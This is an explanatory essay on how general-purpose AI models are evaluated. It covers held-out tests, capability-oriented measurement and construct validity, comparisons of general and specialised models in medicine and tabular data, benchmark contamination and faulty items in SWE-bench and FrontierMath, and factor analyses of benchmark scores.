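# Evaluating general-purpose AI models: finding capabilities beyond known tasks

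## How testing a general model differs from testing a model built for one task

Evaluating a trained machine learning model means measuring what it does, usually to decide whether and how to use it. For most of the field's history, models were task-specific. Each one mapped a defined kind of input to a defined kind of output for a single purpose, and its developers tested it on new examples of that task. A general-purpose model is trained on a broad objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, and people then use it for many tasks that were not part of that objective. Its developers can test it on any one of these tasks, but they also have to find out what it can be used for, including tasks that nobody planned and some that no human can do.

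A hypothetical hospital wants a model to spot tumours in chest scans. It has 10,000 old scans, and a biopsy or later examination has established whether each one shows a tumour. The engineers train a classifier on 8,000 scans and test it on the other 2,000. If 200 of the test scans show a tumour, and the classifier flags 180 of those along with 90 healthy ones, it has found 90% of the tumours and labelled 94.5% of the test scans correctly. The hospital doesn't need to look for other abilities, because the classifier can only take a scan and answer yes or no.

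Suppose the same hospital now buys a language model. A doctor uses it to summarise a patient's notes, a receptionist to translate a letter into Polish, a manager to repair a spreadsheet, and a patient's daughter to find out whether two drugs can be taken together. No single set of 2,000 held-out examples represents all these uses. Someone could build a separate test set for each known use, but nobody has a complete list of what people will use the model for.

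### The held-out test and what it depends on

The hospital's engineers followed the field's standard procedure. It requires a task, a training set of inputs paired with ground truth (the correct answers or outcomes), a held-out set of pairs not used in training, and a metric, such as the share of correct labels. Developers often set aside a third portion, the validation set, for choosing settings, so that the held-out set stays untouched until the end. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data this way the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

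The test works because the classifier was not trained on the locked scans, so it cannot have memorised the answers. If next month's scans come from similar patients and a similar machine, the 90% estimates the share of their tumours it will find, with a standard error of about two percentage points on 200 cases. The estimate becomes unreliable if the patients change or if the engineers adjust the model after seeing its score on the locked scans. A post on Google's policy blog explains that once a team in a machine-learning competition changes its model in response to a held-out score, the model depends on the held-out data, and the public score can keep rising even though true performance does not improve.

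Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that having a single task gives an evaluation three useful properties. It has a clear target, because the developers trained the model to do what the test measures. Its scope is bounded, because evaluators can say which inputs the model will receive and for what purpose. And it is reproducible, because another evaluator with the same inputs, correct outputs and metric can check the result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such tests still face technical and institutional problems, but everyone involved at least agrees on what a good test would look like.

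### What text prediction does to these properties

A language model does have a training target. Developers hide some of the words in a text and train the model to predict them, so the text itself provides the answers (hence "self-supervision"). They can then apply the classical procedure by holding out some text and measuring how much probability the model gives to the words that actually come next. Bommasani, Ethayarajh and Khattab (2021), in the evaluation chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, give two reasons why this isn't enough. First, the scores can't be used to compare models trained on incompatible objectives. Second, a next-word score matters to people only as a proxy, so somebody has to show that better prediction goes with better summaries or sounder advice about drugs. The three researchers grant that the proxy has worked in some settings but expect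 it to fail for more varied capabilities.

So evaluators choose other targets, such as reasoning or linguistic understanding, and write questions meant to measure them. The engineers testing the tumour classifier did not have to choose a target this way. Wang and colleagues consider the relationship between these capability tests and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous", partly because the questions seldom resemble what people use the models for.

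A general model also has no fixed set of tasks. A language model accepts any text, and Cao, Hong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Generalizable Evaluation in the LLM Era* that each prompt can now count as its own task. Users can also combine tasks, for example by asking for the solution to an equation in Latin verse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a prompt rarely has a single correct answer, and that judging an answer is itself a language task, open to the same failures as writing one. A hospital can check a diagnostic model against biopsy results, but the closest equivalent for a summary of a patient's notes is a second doctor's opinion.

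Reproducibility is less of a problem, at least in a narrow sense. If two laboratories use the same version of a model, the same prompts and the same settings, and average over enough runs, they should get about the same number. But that number applies only to that set-up. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a standard set of trivia questions in three ways. It answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction in the prompt, 68.0% with one worked example added, and 71.2% with as many examples as the prompt would hold (typically 10 to 100). The model's internal settings were the same throughout. Which of these should count as GPT-3's trivia score depends on what its users will type. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data for a particular use, creates still more versions, and Wang and colleagues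 conclude that tests of a few such set-ups are a poor guide to the others.

Their claim that the three properties "fall away" is too strong once somebody has settled on a use. If the hospital wants its language model only to sort incoming reports into urgent and routine, it can collect 2,000 reports, have doctors sort them and run a held-out test much as before. An extra worry is contamination, meaning test items or close copies of them in the training data. Keeping the test items locked away is less of a safeguard when the training data includes a good part of the web. The use has a single task even though the model does not, which is one reason Wang and colleagues would have governments regulate uses instead of models. But the hospital would learn nothing from the sorting test about the case of the daughter and her two drugs.

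### Tasks, instances and expected performance

Some notation makes the difficulty more exact. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, treats a task M as a family of instances, each written μ. A task is a kind of problem, such as finding a way through a maze, and an instance is one particular maze. A list of parameters picks out the instance:

μ = M(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

For mazes, the parameters are the width, height, wall layout and goal position. The task space is the set of all possible settings. The task also has a distribution p, which weights each instance by how often it occurs or how much the evaluator cares about it.

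A system π, faced with an instance, produces a response to which the evaluator gives a number, R(π, μ): say 1 if it solves the maze within the time limit and 0 if it doesn't. The same system may succeed on one try and fail on the next, so Burden works with the expected value,

ψ(π, μ) = E[R(π, μ)],

which here is just the success rate over many tries at one maze. He calls this the system's performance on that instance. Averaging over the whole task gives

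Ψ(π, M) = ∫ p(μ) ψ(π, μ) dμ.

Nobody can compute this for a sizeable task, so the evaluator draws N instances and reports the mean result. The tumour classifier's 94.5% is one such mean, with N = 2,000.

An average is one way to summarize the responses. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, describes two others: the worst case, which is the lowest expected performance on any instance of the task, and the best case, which is the highest. The three can differ greatly. Burden imagines Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beating a world champion and then losing to an amateur, and asks in what sense such a machine would be good at chess. The choice of summary matters more for a general-purpose model, because people mean different things when they ask what it can do. The average doesn't show whether the model ever manages a dangerous task, which matters to someone worried about misuse, or whether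 it manages a useful one nearly every time, which matters to someone about to rely on it.

An average score also depends on the mix of tasks in the test. Suppose a system solves every maze up to 10 by 10 and fails on every larger one. The same system would score 80% on a test in which 80% of the mazes are small and 20% on a test in which 20% are small. Burden calls an evaluation that reports either score *performance-oriented*. A *capability-oriented* evaluation would report that the system solves mazes up to 10 by 10. That finding stays the same whatever the mix of mazes, and we can use it to predict that the system will fail on a 12 by 12 maze, even if neither test included one.

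A capability is what a model can do under suitable conditions. Evaluators cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from performance. Capabilities are more informative than scores alone, because a score of 80% on a test of unknown difficulty may mean very little, and two systems that both score 99% may differ greatly on problems harder than those in the test.

This approach requires the evaluator to understand what makes an instance hard. Size was a convenient guess in the maze example, but dead ends or the distance to the goal may matter more. If so, "up to 10 by 10" is wrong and will predict performance badly. An evaluator can test this for mazes in an afternoon by varying one feature at a time. Doing the same for "reasoning" takes a research programme, and a later section covers the scales it has produced.

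### Whether a capability is a real thing

Some people will object that this treats an abstraction as a thing, a mistake philosophers call reification. We observe only that a system solves some mazes and fails others. Saying that it solves them because it has a capability for solving mazes seems to rename the result without explaining it.

Burden accepts the description but denies that the practice is always a mistake. Scientists often use concepts for things they can't observe directly, such as gravity and a body's centre of mass, and treating these as real has not harmed physics. For this to be justified, he says, people have to share an understanding of what the term means, and tests of it have to have construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the capability it is said to measure.

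His example of a test without it is a widely used benchmark (a standard set of test items with a scoring rule) for detecting sentiment, in which a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. A program could find the film's title in the review, look up its average rating online and answer "positive" if the rating is high. Because people mostly write positive reviews of well-rated films, the program might score very well without any grasp of sentiment.

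*Predictive validity* is how well a measured capability forecasts later results. Burden thinks it should come first because the purpose of evaluating a system is to anticipate what it will do later. *External validity* is whether a test still measures the same thing outside the setting it was designed for. A dog scores zero on a written intelligence test, mostly because it can't read. Tests can also overestimate ability. Since the 1990s, computer programs that could do little else have outscored most people on Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test of human reasoning. People who score high tend to have many other skills, but we need new evidence to show that the same is true of a machine. The same caution applies when a language model passes a bar exam.

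Burden's reply makes the philosophical objection an empirical question, and the evidence so far gives the objectors a fair amount of support. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from machine-learning conferences, warns that a high score on a benchmark with poor construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, and compared how each one ranked the models. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" name different capabilities, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more closely than a reasoning benchmark agrees with a knowledge benchmark. But rankings often matched about as well across the labels as within them. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice,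 agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a subject.

BBQ, a set of questions meant to detect social bias, seems to be mislabeled as a bias benchmark. In the study, its accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. That score is often the only bias result companies publish with a new commercial model.

A milder reading of the main finding is that bigger and better-trained models tend to improve at nearly everything, so rankings would agree even if reasoning and knowledge were quite separate abilities. Desai and colleagues also assigned broad labels, and they say that poor agreement is a reason to study a benchmark more closely, not proof that it is flawed. Still, on either reading, a high score on a reasoning benchmark is weak evidence about reasoning *in particular*. A named capability is best treated as a hypothesis,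 which is useful if it predicts results that a plain average would have missed.

### The size of the task space

Why not skip the inference and test everything? Describe the requests that people make of a language model by ten features: the language, the subject, the length of the text, the number of steps, the format of the answer, and five more of that sort. Allow each feature only five levels. The number of combinations is

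5¹⁰ = 9,765,625.

At ten seconds per answer, one copy of the model would need about three years to attempt each combination once. More machines would shorten that, but not the marking, which would take one person about 80 working years at one minute per answer. A test of 1,000 items, each from a different combination, covers about 0.01% of the combinations. Adding an eleventh feature raises the total to 48.8 million. By contrast, mazes that vary only in width and height, at five levels each, come in 25 kinds.

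Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Burden observes that it affects both training and evaluation, since both need examples from all over the space. The problem is one of coverage, which is the share of the relevant tasks or behaviours that a set of tests samples.

An evaluator who wants only a model's average score doesn't need to test every combination. As in an opinion poll, a random sample of 1,000 requests gives the average to within about three percentage points, whether the space holds 25 combinations or ten million. But the sample has to come from the distribution p, the mix of requests that users will really send. The hospital knew its mix of scans, but the maker of a new general-purpose model has to guess the mix of requests, which shifts as people discover new uses. Random sampling is also bad at finding rare behaviour. If a striking behaviour, welcome or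 dangerous, appears in one combination out of every 10,000, a random test of 1,000 items has about a 90% chance of missing it entirely.

The other way to avoid testing every combination is to find structure in how features affect performance. If each feature acted independently, an evaluator could start from one ordinary request and change one feature at a time, and 41 tests would be enough where ten million had seemed necessary. Capability-oriented evaluation relies on a similar assumption, that a manageable number of underlying capabilities accounts for success across the space. Burden argues that with the right account of what drives performance, a test wouldn't need to include everything. The assumption will fail in places. A model that can handle Latin and equations separately may still make mistakes on equations in Latin verse, and only a test of the combination would reveal that.

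Cao and colleagues describe the same mismatch growing over time, because models keep improving with more data and computing power while test sets stay finite. They cite a well-known set of school mathematics problems on which accuracy rose from 74% to 95% within two years, leaving little room to measure further improvement.

### From one test per task to open-ended search

The distinction was drawn before there were many general systems to apply it to. In 2014 Hernández-Orallo proposed task-oriented evaluation for specialised systems and ability-oriented evaluation for general ones. The latter is an earlier name for what Burden calls capability-oriented evaluation. He developed the case in *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2017). By his own account, most applications at the time were specialised, and a test of one was to some extent a test of the people who built it. He suggested,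 for example, that the team behind Deep Blue had really beaten Kasparov.

GPT-3 made it practical to test one model on many tasks. Developers had usually adapted a pretrained language model to a new task by fine-tuning it on thousands or more labelled examples. Each adapted model was in effect built for one task, so a held-out set of examples from that task was enough to test it. Brown and colleagues instead left GPT-3 unchanged and stated the task in the prompt, so trying another task took only a line or two of typing. They tested it on more than two dozen existing datasets and on some tasks of their own, which they chose because the training text was unlikely to contain them. These included unscrambling words, doing three-digit arithmetic, and using a new word in a sentence after seeing it defined once.

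A year later Bommasani, Ethayarajh and Khattab described two ways to evaluate such models, and thought both would be needed. The first is to adapt the model to a wide range of tasks and infer its qualities from the combined results, but a good result may be due as much to clever adaptation as to the underlying model. The second is to measure the model's properties directly, apart from any application, such as whether it can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one. They admitted that nobody quite knew how to do this, and suggested borrowing from tests of people, having people interact with the model, and checking the measurements against later results.

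Their best argument for testing the model directly was in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which raised GPT-3's trivia score from 64.3% to 71.2%. They saw no clear way that ordinary task tests would have revealed this ability; someone had to work with the model and notice it. It was not a complete surprise, though. Brown and colleagues credit earlier work with an attempt at the same thing, which scored only 4% on one set of questions, and they built GPT-3 partly on the hunch that a larger model would do better. The existing datasets could not supply that kind of hunch about where to look.

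Evaluators still have not settled on one approach. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 125 papers into six schools, including benchmarking, a construct-oriented school and an exploratory one. These schools often work in isolation and use the same words differently. A regulator and a company buying software may both ask for a "capability evaluation" when the regulator wants to know if the model is safe to release and the company wants to know if it can process invoices.

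The hospital has three things to find out about its language model: how well the model does a job someone has already named, such as summarising notes; which other jobs it can do that people could name if they tried; and what it can do that nobody has thought to ask about.

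## What tests of known tasks show about a general model

The hospital can start with a known task, such as sorting incoming reports into urgent and routine. It can give the same held-out reports to a language model and to a small classifier built for sorting, and see which makes fewer mistakes. Researchers have run many comparisons like this, and which model does better still varies by field.

### General models against specialists

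In early tests, specialised systems outperformed general models. Soon after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT*, tested it on 25 public language tasks, such as detecting spam, recognising emotions and working out which sense of a word a sentence uses. It scored below the best published result on every task, by about 25% on average, and did worst on tasks where the leading systems also scored poorly, such as recognising emotions. They also tested its successor, GPT-4, on five of the tasks, and its shortfall was much smaller on those about literal meaning. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, also found that ChatGPT's performance was uneven across 20 datasets. It was good at arithmetic reasoning but weak at sequence tagging, which means labelling the words of a sentence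 one by one.

Those models are long out of date, but on one very common job the specialists still have a clear lead. The job is to predict one column of a table from the others, for example whether a patient has heart disease from their age and test results. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, put the training rows and the test rows into a single prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released in February 2026, and let it answer without tools. They compared it with eight standard classifiers, most of them decades old. To average over datasets of unequal difficulty they rescaled each accuracy:

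normalised score = (accuracy − majority) / (best − majority)

Here "majority" is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, and "best" is the accuracy of the best classifier. Claude's score averaged about 0.42 across 11 small datasets. If majority is 60% and best is 90%, a score of 0.42 corresponds to about 73% accuracy.

Garnelo and Czarnecki then looked for the cause. Claude had no trouble reading the tables. When they hid the answer in one of up to 60 columns, it found and copied it. Neither rounding the numbers nor asking for fewer predictions at a time helped. But the number of columns mattered, and with about 16 or more, Claude did no better than guessing on most datasets, while the classifiers held steady or improved. Garnelo and Czarnecki have an interest in this result, since they also wrote the white paper for a rival model built for tables. They also barred Claude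 from writing code, whereas a user who allowed it could ask Claude to fit one of the classifiers.

In forecasting, whether a general model or a specialist does better depends on the series. *The Complexity Router* (2026) uses 5,089 time series to compare lightweight specialists with general models, which developers train in advance on many kinds of series. It scores forecasts by dividing their average error by that of a naive forecast, so lower is better. Using a general model for every series gave a score of 0.989. Using it only for the 30% of series that suited it best, and specialists for the rest, improved the score slightly to 0.970 and cut computation by 70%.

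Another option is to let the general model use a specialised one. In *ODTQA-FoRe* (2026), a test of questions about future data, language models did better when they passed the forecasting to a specialised model than when they did it themselves. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) argues that in results like this the language model is directing specialised computation, not replacing it. Rezaee reviewed 186 papers on nine kinds of data and found no evidence that language models generally replace specialised ones. Where direct tests existed, apparent parity came from extra information, contamination or computation done outside the language model. Rezaee screened the papers alone, so the selection is open to question, but these three explanations are worth checking whenever a general model appears to match a specialised one.

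The sharpest disagreement is in medicine, where two studies in June 2026 compared OpenEvidence, a question-answering tool for doctors, with leading general models and reached opposite conclusions. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, tested them on 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 500 items from the HealthBench benchmark and 100 real queries from doctors. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 97.4% on the exam questions and OpenEvidence got 89.6%. On HealthBench, GPT-5.2 scored 88 out of 100 and OpenEvidence scored 62.6. Twelve clinicians reviewed the answers to the real queries blind, and the general models did better there too.

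In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), Feng, Patel and colleagues showed 149 doctors pairs of anonymous answers to 620 real questions, matched to each doctor's specialty. Each system's score was its wins minus its losses, as a share of its comparisons. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1% and GPT-5.5 −21.1%. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking.

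### What makes a comparison unfair

Each study took its real questions from a source that may have favored the system that won. Feng and colleagues used questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence, and they note that the NYU questions came from a hospital's ChatGPT service. Doctors may well ask the two services different questions. OpenEvidence also ran the survey for Feng and colleagues, and only 1.8% of the 12,000 doctors it emailed responded. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports OpenEvidence's claim that the NYU team had asked for access to its system to build a competitor and had not disclosed this. Oermann stands by the study and replies that the team disclosed its relevant interests as the journal's policies require.

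The source of the questions can't be the whole explanation, because both studies also used HealthBench. OpenEvidence trailed by at least 14 points on it in the NYU study, but in the other study its wins on accuracy exceeded its losses by 14% of comparisons. The results may differ because the NYU team had three AI models mark the answers, whereas Feng and colleagues had doctors choose between two. However, when Feng and colleagues had three general models repeat the doctors' comparisons, the models generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best, though GPT-5.5 was noticeably biased toward its own answers. The studies also tested different versions of the models, and nobody has yet separated the effects of these differences.

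Unequal exposure to the test material can favour either the general model or the specialised one. The NYU study's peer reviewers objected that general models had trained on the answers to the public question sets. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* gave the advantage to a small model, which was fine-tuned on a hospital's own data and sorted patients' requests better than two far larger language models that had never seen that data. A hospital choosing a sorting tool has good reason to count this advantage, since it could fine-tune a small model too. The result is much weaker evidence about what the larger models could do after the same training.

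Effort spent on prompts matters in the same way. OpenEvidence had tuned its product for these users, while Feng and colleagues gave the general models little instruction beyond the question. Feng and colleagues describe their result as a comparison of the systems as a doctor would encounter them, not as a measure of the best the models can do. With better prompts, the models may do a good deal better. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* recounts an earlier experiment, Medprompt, in which prompting methods alone brought a general model up to or above the level of models with specialised medical training on standard tests.

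Even a fair comparison of two products may reveal little about the effect of specialisation, because the products usually differ in size and age as well. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but warns against concluding that medical training is useless because of such differences between the models. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) uses a better design, comparing general and medical versions from the same model family.

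Accuracy tables also tend to leave out cost. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports a 500-fold difference in computing cost between the smallest version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, and the most expensive model in the comparison. A table of 100,000 rows and 20 columns doesn't fit into Claude's prompt, and Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate that if it did, it would cost about $80 each time someone gave it to Claude. An ordinary classifier can handle such a table on a laptop.

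A human baseline requires further choices. Suppose five nurses sort the hospital's reports, and they average 85% while the best of them gets 95%. A model that scores 90% could be reported as better or worse than a nurse, depending on whether the baseline is the average score or the best one. Experts may also disagree on the right answer. When two doctors in the study by Feng and colleagues rated the same pair of answers on a five-step scale, their ratings fell within one step of each other only about three-quarters of the time.

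### Collections of tasks and their averages

Testing a general model on one task leaves its other abilities untested, so evaluators assemble collections of tasks. What the total score means depends on how they choose those tasks. Srivastava and colleagues built BIG-bench (2022) through an open call. Several hundred researchers contributed more than 200 tasks, so it samples what researchers found interesting and thought would be difficult for models. For HELM (2022), Liang and colleagues at Stanford started instead from a grid of possible uses. They picked 16 core scenarios from it and measured qualities such as fairness and efficiency alongside accuracy. For Humanity's Last Exam (2025), Phan and colleagues collected some 2,500 difficult questions from specialists and screened out those that leading models could already answer. This screening guaranteed low scores at launch, so we can infer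 little from them about how far the models were from expert knowledge in general.

The usual summary of a collection is a plain average, which counts every task equally. Hardly anyone believes that the tasks matter equally, and the weights can decide the winner. In this made-up example, two models take a collection of exam-question tests and summary-writing tests:

| | Each exam test | Each summary test | Average of 8 exam and 2 summary tests | Average of 3 exam and 7 summary tests |
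|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 84.0% | 69.0% |
| Model B | 78% | 80% | 78.4% | 79.4% |

Both models are the same in the last two columns. Model A leads when exam tests make up more than 62.5% of the collection, and Model B leads when they make up less. The designers may not have meant to favor either model, but if exam questions are cheap to collect and summaries are expensive to mark, the collection will fill up with exam questions. A model is sure to keep its lead under any weighting only if it wins on every task.

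Real average scores can also hide a model's weaknesses. On *PsychiatryBench* (2025), a collection of psychiatric tasks, MedGemma averages 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. But MedGemma's strengths are mostly in classification and recall. It scored 81.7% on writing management plans, against about 96% for the best general models. The average is therefore the wrong score to use for both a clinic that wants help coding diagnoses and one that wants treatment plans.

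### Whether any collection can stand for general ability

Better weights wouldn't satisfy Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), who object to treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to general AI. The title of their paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, alludes to a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. He walks through rooms of particular things until he reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

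The argument against treating a benchmark score as a measure of generality is about construct validity. A benchmark is a finite set of items that people chose for particular reasons, while general ability, if the phrase means anything, covers an unlimited range of tasks. A score therefore measures success on the chosen items, and the test can't support the further claim that it measures generality. Adding more items doesn't solve this, because there are always tasks the benchmark leaves out. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) adds that questions with known answers can't test whether a system produces new insights, and that a system can reach a correct answer in many ways that don't involve general intelligence.

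*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes replacing a fixed list of tasks with randomly generated worlds, as varied as possible, and measuring how efficiently a system reaches different goals in them. Because the worlds are random, nobody picks the individual test items and a system can't memorise them. But someone still has to write the program that generates the worlds, and that program limits how varied they can be.

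A more modest reply works better in practice. Nobody can draw a random sample of all tasks, but a benchmark's makers can name some tasks that are not in it and say how well the score will predict results on them, and other people can then check that claim. The argument of Raji and colleagues refutes the claim that a score *is* general ability, but it doesn't rule out this kind of prediction. Whether today's benchmarks predict well is a separate question, and it is harder to answer because most of them mix several demands in one score.

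### Contamination and faulty items

A benchmark becomes a worse measure of even its own tasks with use. One reason is contamination, which Garnelo and Czarnecki tested for by removing every example of one category from the prompt and then asking for labels for the missing examples. A method that learns only from the prompt must score zero because it has never seen the category, and all eight classifiers scored zero. Claude labelled the missing examples almost perfectly on two textbook datasets, about irises and breast cancer. It may have known about irises in general rather than memorised the dataset, but either way the score did not measure learning from the prompt. Garnelo and Czarnecki dropped such datasets from the main comparison.

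SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination can combine with faulty items. It consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model receives the code and a description of a bug, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in 2024 after engineers had reviewed the problems, and for a time it was a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests required details that the description never mentioned. One accepted a solution only if it contained a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix with a different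 name would fail.

A programmer could hardly guess that name, but a model that had seen the original fix could remember it. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some of them. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one its reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. Success on problems like these depends more on memory than on programming skill.

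The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. If none of these could be solved without inside knowledge, an excellent programmer could score at most about 84%, leaving little to measure beyond the 80.9% that the best models had already reached.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which AI agents judged 200 of the tasks broken and human engineers judged 249 broken, for an overall estimate of about 30%. If every broken task were impossible to pass, no model could have scored above about 70%, so models must be passing some of them. They can do so because some tests were lax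 enough to accept an incomplete fix. Broken tasks can therefore raise or lower a score, and the total alone doesn't show which has happened.

### Saturation

A benchmark also stops being useful when models get nearly everything right. FrontierMath Tier 4 was meant to delay this for years. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, by Epoch AI, which runs the test, describes 50 research-level problems written by professional mathematicians, some of which could take an expert weeks. The best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025, and GPT-5 Pro then reached 13%. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that takes the figure from OpenAI's announcement.

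The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. The correction explains only a little of the rise. A score of 5% on the original test means two or three correct answers, and even if all of them were among the 31 problems with nothing wrong, the score on those 31 would be under 10%.

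Contamination is a reasonable concern here too. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used for scoring in the original version. Epoch AI withheld the other 20 from OpenAI. If GPT-5.4 Pro had benefited from OpenAI having the solutions, it should have done better on the 28, but it solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 withheld problems. With so few problems, the difference may be due to chance, but it gives no sign of contamination. The same check would be worth repeating for the 97.6%.

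A model that saturates a mathematics benchmark can still fail at harder mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had a nearly perfect score on Tier 4, scored 3% on these problems.

### What a score still supports

A high score on new, carefully checked items is good evidence that the model can do problems of that kind under the conditions of the test. Even one correct answer shows that the model can solve at least one such problem, whatever its average score, provided the answer can't be guessed and the model's developers have never seen the problem. A high score on old public items is much weaker evidence until someone has checked for memorised answers.

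Faulty questions can distort scores more than rankings, because a broken question often lowers every model's score. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, scores rose but the order of the models stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Contamination is more likely to distort a ranking, because some models may have seen the answers while others have not.

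A low score shows that the model failed with that prompt, those tools and that marking scheme. This may be all a buyer needs. If the language model sorts the hospital's reports badly in the set-up that the staff will actually use, the hospital should buy the small classifier. Someone worried about misuse needs to know whether the model could succeed in any set-up, which requires further experiments. Garnelo and Czarnecki changed one thing at a time and ruled out the table format and the length of the numbers as causes of Claude's failure. They didn't test letting the model write code, which a determined user would try first.

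## Measuring capabilities to predict results on new tasks

A hospital that has tested its language model on sorting reports and summarising notes still doesn't know how well the model will do a new task. The staff could build a test set for each new task, but it would take less effort to measure a few capabilities once, work out how much of each the task requires, and predict the result from that. Since most benchmarks mix several demands in one score, researchers have tried to separate the demands in two ways. Some look for common factors in the scores of many models, and others rate every test item on scales fixed in advance.

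### A common factor in the scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others too. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how much of the variation in scores this tendency explains. Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores each. The analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

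The first sum accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even: 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI calls this sum general capability, because a model with a high value on it is good at most things.

To see whether the rest was more than noise, Epoch AI ran the same analysis on random numbers in a table of the same shape. Only one further component stood out from the random ones, and barely. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates software or plays a long game, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest all came from OpenAI.

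Epoch AI offers two possible reasons why one component explains so much. In the "deep" case, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but they improve together because customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. But on a task that no developer had worked on, a general score would predict the result well in the deep case and badly in the contingent one.

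The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent case. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI suggests a better test: finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

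The size of the main component may also be misleading. Most models have not been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with scores from the five most similar models, which probably makes the data look more orderly than it is. The number of factors also depends on which models are in the sample. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in an earlier set of scores, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. A few months later, Ilić and Gignac found only one. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the samples contained different models (*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, 2026). Psychologists can use this kind of analysis because the human population stays much the same from one year to the next, which isn't true of the population of models.

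### Scales fixed in advance

Exam boards often use item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together, from a table of who answered what correctly. The estimates depend on the group of candidates, and the method can't estimate the difficulty of a question that no one has answered. Zhou and colleagues (2025) developed ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", to produce scales without either drawback. Their paper appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026.

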